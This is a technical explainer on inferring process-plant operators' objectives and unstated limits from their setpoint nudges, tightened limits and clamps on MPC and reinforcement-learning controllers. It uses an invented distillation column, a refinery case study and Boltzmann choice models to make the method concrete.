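# Inferring operator objectives and unstated constraints from setpoint changes and limit clamps

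## What operators change short of taking over

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants run for long stretches under automatic control, while operators in a control room watch the controllers and step in when something looks wrong. An operator may switch a controller off and run the unit by hand. A milder option is to leave the controller running and move a target, tighten a limit or hold a flow at one value. A correction is any such change to the controller's targets or limits while it stays on.

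An operator may correct the controller without recording the reason, which could be useful to know. The operator may care more about steam than the controller's designers assumed, or may respect a bound they never entered. Methods for inferring such preferences and bounds from corrections come mostly from robotics and from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. So far, there is little direct evidence of how well these methods work in process plants.

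### Targets, limits and the controllers that use them

The simplest controller regulates a single measurement. Someone enters a setpoint, the value to hold, and the controller opens or closes a valve until the measurement matches it. Boder's *Switching off*, a consultant's account of why operators abandon advanced controllers, compares this to cruise control in a car. The car's speed is the controlled variable and the throttle is the manipulated variable. On a plant, the controlled variables include temperatures, pressures and purities, and the manipulated variables are mostly flows and valve positions. Either kind can have a high and a low limit.

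Single controllers of this type interfere with each other when the variables interact. More steam to a distillation column, for example, shifts its temperatures, purities and pressure. Plants therefore often add a layer of model predictive control (MPC), which dates from around 1980. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) names two features that set MPC apart: models that link every manipulated variable to the controlled variables it affects, and a mathematical optimisation that finds the most efficient way to bring the process to its best operating point. At each step, typically every minute or so, the controller predicts where the process is heading, calculates the series of future moves that scores best within the limits, makes the first move and then repeats the calculation.

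"Scores best" refers to the objective, a formula that adds up everything the controller should take into account. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective for a Honeywell controller on a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products. Each variable can appear in the formula twice, once with a price per unit and once with a penalty on its squared distance from a setpoint. The multipliers on these terms, called objective weights, determine how much a tonne of steam counts relative to, say, a degree of temperature. The controller also has 58 limits, a high and a low one for each of 29 variables.

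A plant is usually most profitable when it runs close to its limits. Boder describes how good control reduces the scatter in a variable, so that the plant can run closer to a constraint without crossing it, much as a driver might set cruise control to 69 on a 70 mph road. Anyone who changes a limit therefore often changes how the whole plant runs.

MPC also makes moves that look wrong to people who are used to single controllers. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues describe a paper machine with two moisture readings and two steam pressures. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its high limit. Two separate controllers would bring the first moisture back to its setpoint and leave the second off target. The MPC lets the first moisture drift below its setpoint because that brings the second closer to its own. This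 move is correct by the controller's objective, but Forbes and colleagues write that it looks like an overreaction to many operators.

A reinforcement-learning (RL) controller does most of its computation beforehand. It applies a policy, a learned rule that turns the plant's current state into a control action, which is trained to keep the accumulated cost low. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, contrast this with MPC, which repeats its optimisation at every step. They add that MPC has the major advantage of including limits explicitly in its optimisation, whereas standard RL does not guarantee that the controller will respect them.

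*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out trial-and-error learning with partly trained controllers on a working plant, on grounds of safety and cost, and prefers training on historical process data. Each entry in such data records the plant's state, an action, its cost and the next state. Offline reinforcement learning uses these entries to look for a better policy without touching the plant. It is weak on actions missing from the data, because nothing there can correct a wrong guess about them, and some algorithms deliberately assign such actions a pessimistic cost. Operators' past corrections can leave such gaps. If operators held a steam flow at 17 t/h throughout the recorded period, the data contain almost nothing about 18 t/h.

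After initial training, a controller can be adjusted on the live plant. In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), Gil and colleagues trained a controller for the acidity of an open photobioreactor, a vessel of living cells exposed to the weather, on the trajectories of a conventional controller. In an eight-day trial, it ran the real vessel by day and they fine-tuned it every night. Bloor and colleagues report a similar sequence on an industrial distillation column, where the historical data showed the stepwise changes typical of manual operation. The longest run used a different design, an RL controller that its developers trained on a simulator they had built from plant data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, this controller has run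 a butadiene column in Japan for more than four years, inside rule-based limits and with operators free to stop it. These cases are exceptions so far. Bloor and colleagues see a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use, and the field accounts of operators clamping and tightening limits concern MPC rather than RL.

### An invented column

This example uses an invented distillation column with invented numbers. The column is simple enough to keep the later arithmetic short.

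Steam heats the bottom of the column, vapour rises, and liquid runs down against it. The controller has one manipulated variable, the steam flow u, in tonnes per hour (t/h), and it minimises

(u − 18)²

in units of lost margin per hour. Less steam than 18 t/h spoils the separation and more steam than that costs more than it earns, so the controller runs at 18. A flow of 17 loses 1 unit an hour and a flow of 16 loses 4.

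Rising vapour meets resistance, which instruments show as a pressure drop between the bottom and the top. Here the pressure drop is

8u + 1.2F mbar,

where F is the feed to the column in t/h. Above 250 mbar the column floods, meaning that the vapour holds the liquid up and the separation fails. The operators know this. The controller has no such limit and no model of the pressure drop, which makes 250 mbar a hidden limit: a bound that the operators respect and that is missing from the controller.

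| Feed F (t/h) | Pressure drop at u = 18 (mbar) | Most steam without flooding (t/h) | Least margin lost without flooding (units/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 | 19.25 | 0 |
| 90 | 252 | 17.75 | 0.06 |
| 95 | 258 | 17.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 264 | 16.25 | 3.06 |

The omission does no harm at low feed rates. With 18 t/h of steam, the pressure drop reaches 250 mbar at a feed rate of 88.3 t/h. Above that feed rate, the controller floods the column unless an operator intervenes.

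A real column has more variables to adjust than the one in this example, it takes time to respond, and its flooding limit is not a straight line. The example ignores the time lags and compares only steady states. Vargan and colleagues make the same simplification for their real unit.

### Nudge, tightened limit, clamp

Suppose the feed is 90 t/h, the controller's steam limits are 12 and 24 t/h, and the operator wants to lower the steam to 17.5 t/h, which would bring the pressure drop to 248 mbar. The operator can do this in three ways without switching anything off.

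A setpoint nudge is a small change to the target. When the operator enters 17.5 in place of 18, the controller minimises (u − 17.5)² but can still use its full range from 12 to 24 t/h.

Tightening a limit narrows the controller's range but leaves its objective unchanged. Suppose the operator lowers the high limit on the steam flow, u, from 24 to 17.5. The controller still minimises (u − 18)², so it holds the flow at 17.5, although it is still allowed to go lower. The limit is called binding because it changes what the controller does. The optimisation also gives the limit a shadow price, which measures how much relaxing it would improve the objective. If the operator had lowered the limit only to 20, it would have been slack and the steam flow would have stayed at 18.

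An operator clamps a variable by setting its low and high limits close together. If the limits on steam flow are 17.4 and 17.5, the controller can barely change the flow. The operator has in effect taken over the steam, even though the controller is still on and a log of its running hours would show nothing unusual.

The tightened limit, the clamp and the nudge all put the steam at 17.5 t/h, at a cost of 0.25 units of margin an hour, so nobody could tell from that day's steam flow alone which one the operator had used. Their effects differ when conditions change. Suppose steam becomes more expensive and an engineer lowers the economic optimum in the objective from 18 to 17 t/h. The controller goes down to 17 by itself under the tightened limit, but stops at 17.4 under the clamp. Under the nudge, the outcome depends on whether the engineer's new figure overwrites the operator's.

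The operator was trying to limit the pressure drop but could adjust only the steam, and none of the three corrections specifies a pressure drop. If the feed climbs to 100 t/h, a steam flow of 17.5 gives 260 mbar and the column floods despite the correction. If the feed falls back to 80 t/h, a steam flow of 18 would be safe again, but the plant keeps losing 0.25 units an hour until someone remembers to undo the change.

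With several variables, the effect of an operator's limits can be counted in degrees of freedom, the number of quantities the controller can still choose independently. Boder illustrates this for a column with two adjustable variables, the top temperature and the reboiler flow at the bottom. Their limits enclose a window of permitted operation, and tightening a limit cuts a strip off it. Clamping a manipulated variable removes one degree of freedom directly, while clamping a controlled variable uses one up because the controller must dedicate a manipulated variable to holding it constant.

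Changing a setpoint affects an RL controller only if the policy was trained with the setpoint as an input, which Bloor and colleagues discuss as goal-conditioned RL. A limit can be applied outside the policy, by clipping its output. An MPC replans its other moves around a new limit at the next step, whereas a policy that doesn't take the limit as an input keeps computing the same actions as before. If engineers fine-tune the policy each night on the day's data, which include the clamp, the policy may learn the clamp without anyone having checked whether it was a good idea.

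### A cracking unit with nothing left to optimise

Boder describes a case in which operators' clamps left an optimiser with no degrees of freedom. A refinery had asked him to look at a large control scheme on a catalytic cracking unit, where the optimiser sat above separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator, the debutaniser and several smaller distillation columns. Operators had switched the optimiser off and left it off for quite a while. Boder found that nearly all the controllers beneath it had no room left to make adjustments. Operators had clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the limits on controlled variables, which can include product analyses, valve positions and the pressure drops that warn of flooding. The clamps had built up gradually, so no single operator need have intended their combined effect.

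Boder calls clamping the most common issue he has seen with multivariable controllers, and says he has met it in petrochemical units as well as refineries. His claim rests on his own 39 years of experience, not a survey. He does not say how many units he has in mind or how many had no such trouble, and a consultant mostly sees controllers that have gone wrong. Two other accounts are consistent with his. In 2006, Oil & Gas Journal described limits "pinched in by operators" as a common sight. Vargan and colleagues examined 48 hours of data from their cracking unit and found that, at one point, three limits that operators had tightened from the documented values were holding the controller back. The changes were small, for example from 326 to 316 and from 195 to 191.5 in the units of the variable. Operators restored one limit after 12 hours, and Vargan and colleagues thought the other two deserved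 a closer look.

Boder first explains the clamping on the cracking unit as a temptation that training and discipline should teach operators to resist. He argues that clamping turns an optimising controller back into one that merely holds setpoints. But one of the reasons he lists for operators switching controllers off could also justify clamping. The controller may lack a key constraint, either because the designers left it out or because it only began to matter later. An operator who sees the controller heading for a bound that only the operators know of has good reason to restrain it, as a high limit on steam would do on the invented column. Boder also allows for the opposite case, in which the controller relieves a constraint by a correct combination of moves that the operators dislike. Vargan and colleagues add the more ordinary motive of steadying part of the process during a disturbance,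 for which operators tighten limits that they should put back afterwards. When they forget, they leave a stale limit, one whose reason no longer applies.

Boder reports that most plants let operators change limits freely and drop non-critical variables from the controller, while a few lock some of the limits. At those few, operators can switch the controller on or off and change only the limits they need for running the unit. Locking prevents operators from clamping the controller so tightly that it becomes useless, and when they switch it off, engineers have to deal with the cause. The drawback, according to Boder, is that good operators lose some room to be creative. Locking also leaves engineers with less to learn from corrections. If an operator moves the steam limit from 24 to 17.5 at a feed of 90 t/h, an engineer can see which variable was involved, in which direction and by how much.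 If the operator switches the controller off instead, the engineer knows only that something was wrong.

### Why a correction is evidence

An optimising controller uses an objective and a set of limits to choose an action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from the behaviour and estimates the objective that would make it sensible. Constraint inference estimates the limits from behaviour when the objective is already known. The objective is what somebody is trying to achieve, and a constraint is what they will not accept on the way. On the column, the margin is part of the objective and the 250 mbar limit is a constraint.

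Both methods can work from ordinary records of a plant under manual control, but those records lack the comparison that a correction provides between two options in the same situation. The operator saw on the screen that the controller had settled on 18 t/h and changed it to 17.5, with the same feed and equipment, because the difference seemed worth acting on. With MPC, the objective and limits are also on file, so an engineer can reconstruct exactly what the operator overruled.

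Not every correction, though, reflects a considered judgement about the plant, and one made for another reason looks the same in the log as one that saved the column from flooding. Oil & Gas Journal observes that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes constraints they do not understand. In the paper machine example from Forbes and colleagues, the operator who objects has not seen the trade-off. The same may happen with learned controllers. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that even a well-performing one can run a plant so differently from the familiar rules that operators are less willing to accept it. Boder adds that some operators just prefer to run the plant themselves.

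Process control also has little experience with IRL. Bloor and colleagues mention it briefly as a way to use existing process knowledge where new data are expensive. They cite Anandan and colleagues, who used IRL to recover the operating policy of a crystallisation process from an expert. That expert was a nonlinear MPC whose objective was already known.

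## Turning plant logs into a record of corrections

When an operator lowers the steam limit on the column, the control system usually records the change in an event journal, alongside alarms, start-ups and changes by other software. An engineer who wants to learn from operators' corrections has to separate them from the other entries, including changes made by other people. The engineer must also calculate the move the controller would have made without the operator's change, because no journal contains it.

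### Finding the operators' changes

Most process plants keep a historian, a central database of sensor readings and events. According to *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, it usually includes an audit trail of manual interventions such as setpoint changes, which plants rarely use afterwards. The medium-sized power plant in that study stored 8,000 signals and generated about 80 million events a year, most of them unrelated to corrections. *Monitoring Safety of Process Operations Using Industrial Workflows*, by Dasani, Shah and colleagues, examines a three-hour boiler start-up at the University of Alberta's heating plant. The log held 735 alarms and events, spread over about 225 columns, and only 23 messages concerned the burner sequence under study.

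The journal of operator actions may never have been switched on, or may not go back far enough. AVEVA's instructions for one Foxboro set-up include a step to switch it on. By default, the journal described in Emerson's *DeltaV Event Chronicle* (2017) deletes its oldest records as it approaches 100 MB, or roughly 350,000 records, and keeps no archive. A single workstation collecting all 80 million yearly events from a plant like the one above would hold less than two days of them.

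The engineer extracts from the surviving records every change to a setpoint, high limit or low limit that the controller uses, then checks these changes against the controller's own history. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues list four values that describe each variable at every controller cycle: the measurement, the target chosen by the optimiser, the upper limit and the lower limit. Comparing each minute's limits with the previous minute's reveals changes that the journal missed, but not who made them.

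Limits also move when engineers retune controllers, recipes load values for a different product, or higher-level optimisers send new targets. The user account is the obvious way to tell these changes from an operator's. *6.4.3 AuditEventType*, part of the OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging industrial data, provides fields for the user of the software that requested an action and for whether the action could be performed. A rejected entry never reached the controller, so it does not count as a correction. An entry under an operator's name may still be a number that the planning department ordered. Such an entry should stay in the record with a note of where the number came from, since it reflects the planners' wishes.

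Operators also often reach a value in several steps. Someone watching the pressure drop might lower the steam limit from 24 to 19, then to 18, then to 17.5 within a few minutes. These three changes are one correction, from 24 to 17.5. The boiler log that Dasani and colleagues show has five entries for one burner within 52 seconds, but the commanded state changed only once, from off to on. Schmidt and colleagues group events into episodes by how close together they occur. A longer window puts more events in each episode, and they describe the choice of length as work in progress. For the column, a sensible window is the time it takes to settle. An operator who changes the limit again before then is still looking for the right value; after that, a change is a response to the result.

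### What to store with each change

A record of a correction starts with the old and new values. The OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType* requires both, but not every system logs both. The log entry in VTScada's *RecordManualDataInEventLog* lists the new value, the user and the workstation, so the engineer would have to take the old value from the preceding entry or from the history of the limits.

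The record should also identify who made each correction, or at least which shift. A practitioner interviewed in Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* argues that all shifts should set limits consistently, which implies that they sometimes don't. If one shift regularly sets the steam limit half a tonne lower than another at the same feed, an engineer can discover this only if the record includes the shift.

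Choosing which plant measurements to record with each correction is harder, because nobody knows in advance which one the operator was watching. Schmidt and colleagues average the signals shortly before an intervention, compare them with their long-term values and flag large differences as possible causes. For their plant, they applied this to the signals that were part of the intervention. On the column, that would mean checking the steam flow and missing the pressure drop, which the operator cared about but the controller does not use. It is safer to record every measurement on the unit just before the change, because the correction soon alters the readings.

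Any stated reason for a change belongs in the record too. A setpoint log documented by GE has room for an 80-character comment from the person making the change, and shift logs often contain more. At the Alberta heating plant, the burner sequence departed from the written procedure. According to the shift supervisor's log, the boiler had started from hot standby, when the crew did not need to rotate the burners. Without that note, an analyst might have concluded that the crew was careless.

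Finally, the engineer notes when someone undid the change. In *Simultaneous Process Mining of Process Events and Operator Actions for Alarm Management*, Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues (2022) need similar information for alarms. Before mining can start, the log has to contain the start and end of each alarm and the operator actions it triggered. A changed limit can stay in place for a long time. Elnawawi and colleagues write that operating conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and that people may forget to restore the limit in the meantime.

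### What the controller would have done

The move the controller would have made matters most because it is the option the operator rejected. Without it, a log entry for a steam limit of 17.5 t/h is hard to interpret. If the controller would have moved the flow to 18 t/h, the operator gave up 0.25 units of margin an hour. If expensive steam had already brought the economic optimum down to 17 t/h, the same limit had no effect on the flow. The inference methods in the later sections all compare the operator's choice with the available alternative, so they need a record of both.

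The last reading before the correction is a poor substitute for the value the flow was heading towards. Suppose the steam flow was climbing from 16 towards 18 and had reached 16.8 when the operator imposed a limit of 17.5. Judged by that reading, the limit seems to leave the controller plenty of room, but it stopped the flow half a tonne short of 18.

The engineer can calculate the missing move by solving the controller's problem again with the original limit:

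1. Collect the objective, the model, the limits and the measurements as they stood at the time.
2. Solve the problem with the operator's limits. The answer should match the targets that the real controller recorded. If it does not, something in the copy is wrong.
3. Restore the one limit that the operator changed, leave everything else as it was, and solve again.
4. Compare the two solutions, first by the moves and then by their scores on the original objective.

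A steady-state version of the calculation uses a simple model. In the refinery study by Vargan and colleagues, each controlled variable equals its measured value plus the effect of any change in the manipulated variables:

CVᵢ = CVᵢ(measured) + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (MVⱼ − MVⱼ(measured))

The gain Kᵢⱼ is the eventual change in controlled variable i when manipulated variable j rises by one unit. The calculation starts from measured values, so it includes whatever disturbance was affecting the plant. It leaves out time lags, so it suits corrections that last hours better than ones that last minutes.

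In a record of corrections, the "original limit" needs to be the value just before the correction, because that isolates what this operator did. Using the value in the controller's documentation would instead measure how far the plant has drifted from its design. For a setpoint nudge, the engineer restores the old setpoint in the same way and scores both solutions with the old objective, because under the new objective no nudge would appear to make the result worse.

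Restoring one change at a time can hide an effect that two changes share. Suppose one operator lowers the steam setpoint to 17.5 and another lowers the high limit to 17.5. Restoring only the limit leaves the flow at 17.5 because of the setpoint, and restoring only the setpoint leaves it there because of the limit. Each correction seems to have done nothing, but the controller would run at 18 if both were removed. Solving the problem once more with all the corrections removed would show their combined effect.

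The result holds only for the conditions at the time, so the engineer should repeat the calculation, perhaps every hour, while the correction stays in place.

### The binding test and the shadow price

A limit passes the binding test if restoring it to its old value would change what the controller does. The slack high limit of 20 t/h on the steam flow fails this test. The operator may want to keep the flow below 20 t/h, but the limit never constrained the flow, so the operator had little reason to choose the number carefully. A slack limit is therefore only weak evidence of what the operator wants.

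Checking whether a variable is at its limit is not enough, because the limit may not have changed its value. With a high limit of 18, the steam flow would be at the limit, but the controller would have set it to 18 anyway.

With several variables, a binding limit on one can also change the others. To illustrate this, Elnawawi and colleagues take a window of permitted operation like Boder's and add a limit on one more controlled variable. A limit outside the window leaves the solution where it was, but one that cuts through the window moves the most profitable point. In their example, one manipulated variable then has to move in the opposite direction. They note that on a real unit this might mean less feed or more steam. The record should therefore include the restored solution for every variable, because the operator may have been reacting to any of them.

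On the column, an engineer can work out a binding limit's shadow price by hand. Suppose the operator clamps the steam between 15.9 and 16 t/h. The controller wants more steam, so only the high limit binds. Relative to 18, the clamp costs

(16 − 18)² = 4 units per hour.

To find the shadow price, add the limit to the objective with a multiplier λ:

(u − 18)² + λ(u − 16)

At the best permitted flow, the derivative with respect to u is zero, so 2(u − 18) + λ = 0. With u = 16, this gives

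λ = 2(18 − 16) = 4 units per hour for each t/h.

In this example, the total cost of the clamp and its shadow price, the rate at which that cost starts to fall as the high limit rises, are both 4 by coincidence. They have different units. Raising the limit by 0.1 t/h saves 0.39 units an hour, close to the 0.4 predicted from the shadow price. Raising it by 2 t/h saves 4 units an hour, only half of the predicted 8, because the shadow price falls to zero as the limit approaches 18. The shadow price is thus reliable only for small changes, and the engineer has to solve the problem again for larger ones.

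### A sample record

Six corrections on the invented column might produce the following record. Before each one, the steam limits were 12 and 24 t/h, and the controller was running at the setpoint of 18 t/h.

| No. | Shift | Feed (t/h) | Pressure drop before (mbar) | Change | Stated reason | Undone after | Steam with / without the change (t/h) | Cost (units/h) | Shadow price (units/h per t/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
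| 1 | A | 90 | 252 | High limit 24 → 17.5 | "High dP" | 7 h | 17.5 / 18 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 95 | 258 | High limit 24 → 17 | None | 10 h | 17 / 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 100 | 264 | Limits 12–24 → 15.9–16 | "Column unsteady" | 5 h | 16 / 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 80 | 240 | High limit 24 → 20 | None | 12 h | 18 / 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 90 | 252 | Setpoint 18 → 17.5 | None | 8 h | 17.5 / 18 | 0.25 | – |
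| 6 | C | 80 | 240 | High limit 24 → 17 | None | Still in place | 17 / 18 | 1 | 2 |

Correction 4 fails the binding test. Correction 5 has a cost but no shadow price, because a nudge involves no limit. Correction 6 binds, although the column was in no danger of flooding at a feed of 80 t/h. The total cost of a correction also depends on how long it lasted. If conditions stayed constant, the clamp in correction 3 cost 20 units over its five hours, and the limit in correction 1 cost 1.75 units over seven.

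### Faults in the log

Real logs are messier than this table, and some of their faults would change its meaning. User names are often wrong or missing. GE's log has separate fields for the user who is logged in and the user who entered the setpoint, which matters when one person logs in and a colleague makes the change. Where a log contains only the login, the shift roster is a better guide to who was at the desk. Logs can also attribute software's changes to an operator. According to Emerson's E2 controller manual, when a user's change causes the system to change other values, the log attributes those changes to the user too, so an analyst could mistake one decision for several.

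Rounding can erase a correction. If the log stores whole tonnes, a limit of 17.5 may appear as 18, which is where the controller would have run without the limit. The binding test would then show no effect from a limit that worsened the controller's objective by 0.25 units an hour. Measured flows cause a similar problem because they fluctuate around the target, so the test should use the controller's calculated target with a small tolerance.

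Another layer of control may also overwrite the operator's value. Suppose an optimiser above the controller sends a steam setpoint of 18 every ten minutes, and an operator who wants 17.5 keeps typing it back in. The log then shows a series of brief changes that the operator seems to have abandoned, although the operator never changed their mind. The account logged with each reversal usually shows that the optimiser made it. A real reversal can also go unrecorded. The VTScada setting does not log values that change when someone rolls the system back to an earlier version, so a changed limit would still appear to be in place after a rollback had undone it.

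Sometimes a log entry refers to the wrong equipment. In the Alberta boiler log, entries for burner 1 were tagged as burner 5. The log also contained entries for burner 4, which the crew had not lit. Its flame scanner was so sensitive that it had picked up the flame of burner 1. Dasani and colleagues found both errors by checking the results against plant records and reviewing them with the crew on that shift. A filter on the log alone could have missed them.

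### Tightened limits at a refinery

Vargan and colleagues carried out the pricing part of this procedure on a real controller at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. The controller runs the distillation column that separates the products of the catalytic cracking unit. Their slides divide its 47 variables into 23 controlled variables, 11 manipulated variables and 13 measured disturbances. Each of the 58 limits in the study has two values, one from the technical documentation and one set by the operators. The operators' value is usually tighter, but sometimes looser.

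For each of the 48 hours, Vargan and colleagues solved a steady-state copy of the controller's problem with the operators' limits and obtained the Lagrange multipliers (shadow prices). In Point 26, the hour they describe in detail, eight of the 58 limits were saturated, meaning that the solution had reached them. They dropped one because its variable had gone beyond its soft limit, a bound that the controller may cross at a penalty, and ranked the other seven by multiplier. In the labels, CV stands for controlled variable and MV for manipulated variable.

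| Rank | Limit | Multiplier | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MV 2, high | 24,000,000 | Keep |
| 2 | CV 10, low | 21,000,000 | Keep |
| 3 | MV 4, low | 810,000 | Keep |
| 4 | CV 20, high | 9,999 | Restore the documented value |
| 5 | CV 8, high | 9,999 | Restore the documented value |
| 6 | CV 14, low | 1,380.4 | Keep |
| 7 | CV 1, high | 100 | Restore the documented value |

The four limits marked "keep" still had their documented values. They include the three with the largest multipliers, so a high shadow price does not show that an operator has intervened. Identifying the three tightened limits requires comparing the limits with the documentation.

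Vargan and colleagues then checked the multipliers by restoring each tightened limit in turn, solving again and dividing the change in the objective by the change in the limit. The results matched the multipliers for CV 20 and CV 8, but for CV 1 the result was 93.2 and the multiplier was 100. Both methods ranked the limits in the same order throughout the 48 hours, although this is a weak test at Point 26, where only three limits were listed and two were tied. Each solution took a fraction of a second and only about three limits an hour needed checking, so there is little reason to rely on the multiplier alone on a controller of this size.

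The ranking orders limits by loss per unit, which ignores how far the operators tightened each one. CV 20 and CV 8 have the same multiplier, but the operators had tightened CV 20 by 1 unit and CV 8 by 10, so restoring CV 8 should gain about ten times as much. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers*, a poster by Vargan, Puk and colleagues about the same column, ranks the limits by total loss instead, which is more useful to someone deciding which limit to restore first. The losses are also not necessarily money. Two variables have a multiplier of exactly 9,999, which probably reflects a large number somebody entered into the objective rather than two separate estimates of profit.

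The paper also contains a labelling error of the kind that causes trouble in plant logs. The limit labelled CV 20 in the ranking is labelled MV 20 in the table that checks it. CV 20 is probably correct, because the slides use it in both places and a controller with 11 manipulated variables is unlikely to have one numbered 20. The reported sizes of the changes are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives a range of 0.28 to 1.83 per cent, but the cut from 326 to 316 that it lists for CV 8 is about 3 per cent.

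The hourly results show how long each limit caused a loss. Operators restored the CV 20 limit after 12 hours, as one would expect if they were responding to a temporary disturbance. For CV 1, the poster lists a loss from 1 a.m. on the first day until the end of the data.

Their method calculates the loss from each tightened limit but does not infer why the operator tightened it. It bases its recommendation to restore the documented value on the controller's objective and limits, so it does not account for any hidden limit. Applied to correction 1 on the invented column, the method would find a loss of 0.25 units an hour and recommend raising the steam limit back to 24 t/h. At a feed of 90 t/h, the controller would then return to 18 t/h of steam and flood the column.

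## Modelling how a correction comes about

Every binding correction on the invented column makes performance worse by the controller's own objective. The operators evidently saw some benefit, but there is no record of what it was. To infer it, an engineer has to assume that operators are more likely to make corrections that serve their aims than corrections that don't. A choice model quantifies this assumption by assigning a probability to each correction, given the operator's objective. The engineer can then use the model to infer the objective from the corrections.

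None of the studies in this section took place in a process plant.

### From a log entry to evidence

Suppose the log records that an operator moved the steam setpoint from 18 to 17 t/h. The operator may put more weight on steam than the controller does, perhaps because the boiler house can barely meet demand. The operator may also have meant to type 17.9, or have copied the last shift's figure. The entry is evidence of the operator's objectives only if operators with some objectives were more likely to make it than operators with others.

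Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In a probability model, this amounts to assuming that the push is equally likely under every candidate objective, so the robot learns nothing from it about what the person wants. Losey and colleagues instead model people as pushing in ways that roughly maximise their objective, which makes a downward push more likely from someone who wants the mug lower.

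### The Boltzmann model

The usual formula for this is the Boltzmann model. An operator with objective w chooses option c with probability

P(c | w) = exp(β · V(c, w)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′, w)).

V(c, w) is the value of option c to that operator, and the sum runs over all the operator's options c′. Better options are exponentially more likely, but no option has zero probability. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly value affects the choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and when β is large the best option has nearly all the probability.

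Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the assumption that a person settles for good-enough options, which fall short of the best one by some average amount. Of the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence that plant operators behave that way.

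On the column, suppose the operator wants to minimise

(u − 18)² + wu,

where w is an extra weight on steam that the controller's objective lacks. To keep the arithmetic short, the operator has two options: leave the setpoint at 18 or move it to 17. If w = 2, the nudge lowers the operator's loss from 36 to 35, a gain of 1 unit an hour. If w = 0, the operator agrees with the controller and the nudge loses 1.

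A correction also takes effort. Losey and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the force the person applies. This suits a robot arm better than a keyboard, where typing 16 takes no longer than typing 17.9. For an operator, a fixed penalty per correction is more plausible, and it should include the effort of noticing the problem and explaining the change to the next shift, as well as typing. Here the penalty is 0.5 units an hour, representing a one-off effort spread over the time the operator expects the correction to last.

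The nudge is then worth 0.5 to an operator with w = 2 and −1.5 to an operator with w = 0, while leaving the controller alone is worth 0 to both. With β = 2,

P(nudge | w = 2) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

P(nudge | w = 0) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁰) = 0.047.

An operator with the extra weight on steam is about 15 times as likely to make this nudge. Bayes' rule combines that ratio with what the engineer believed beforehand:

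P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) · P(w).

If the engineer initially thought the two values of w equally likely, the probability of w = 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If the engineer initially gave w = 2 a probability of 0.1, it rises to 0.63. For several corrections, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities, provided that the corrections are independent once the objective is fixed. This condition fails when two operators copy the same number from a shift handover note.

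The result is sensitive to β. With β = 0.5, the nudge favours w = 2 by only 1.75 to 1, and with β = 5 by about 1,700 to 1. An engineer who guesses 5 when the true value is 0.5 will treat a barely informative log entry as close to proof. β also depends on the units of value, so the engineer cannot simply reuse a figure from a robot study and has to estimate β from the plant's own data.

Bayes' rule also cannot assign probability to an explanation that is not among the candidates. At a feed of 95 t/h, moving the steam from 18 to 17 brings the pressure drop from 258 to exactly 250 mbar, so an operator may well make that change to stop the column flooding. The calculation above would still give w = 2 a probability of 0.94, because the only other candidate is an operator who agrees with the controller.

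### What else the operator could have done

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula contains every option the operator had, but the log records only the one they took. Jeon and colleagues centre their account on these options. For each kind of feedback, they ask which options the person was choosing from and what the robot would have done under each. They call the rule that maps options to robot behaviour a grounding function. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the options are to switch it off, after which it stays where it is, or to do nothing, in which case it completes its planned motion. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the options wrongly can lead to a worse estimate of what the person wants.

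The inference depends heavily on which options the operator had. In the column example, suppose the shift supervisor had ordered a cut of at least one tonne, so that the operator was choosing between 17 and 16 t/h. An operator with w = 0 loses 1 unit at 17 and 4 at 16, and chooses 17 with probability 0.998. An operator with w = 2 gains 1 unit at 17 and nothing at 16, and chooses 17 with probability 0.88. The same log entry now favours w = 0 by 1.13 to 1, whereas it favoured w = 2 by 15 to 1 when the operator could also stay at 18.

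For the three kinds of correction, the options on the column are as follows.

| Correction | What the operator could have entered | What the controller would do |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint nudge | Any setpoint between the limits of 12 and 24 t/h, or no change | Run at the new setpoint |
| Tightened limit | Any high limit below 24 or low limit above 12, or no change | Stay at 18 if the new range includes it, otherwise run at the nearest limit |
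| Clamp | Any narrow pair of limits between 12 and 24, or no change | Stay within the pair, even if the objective changes |

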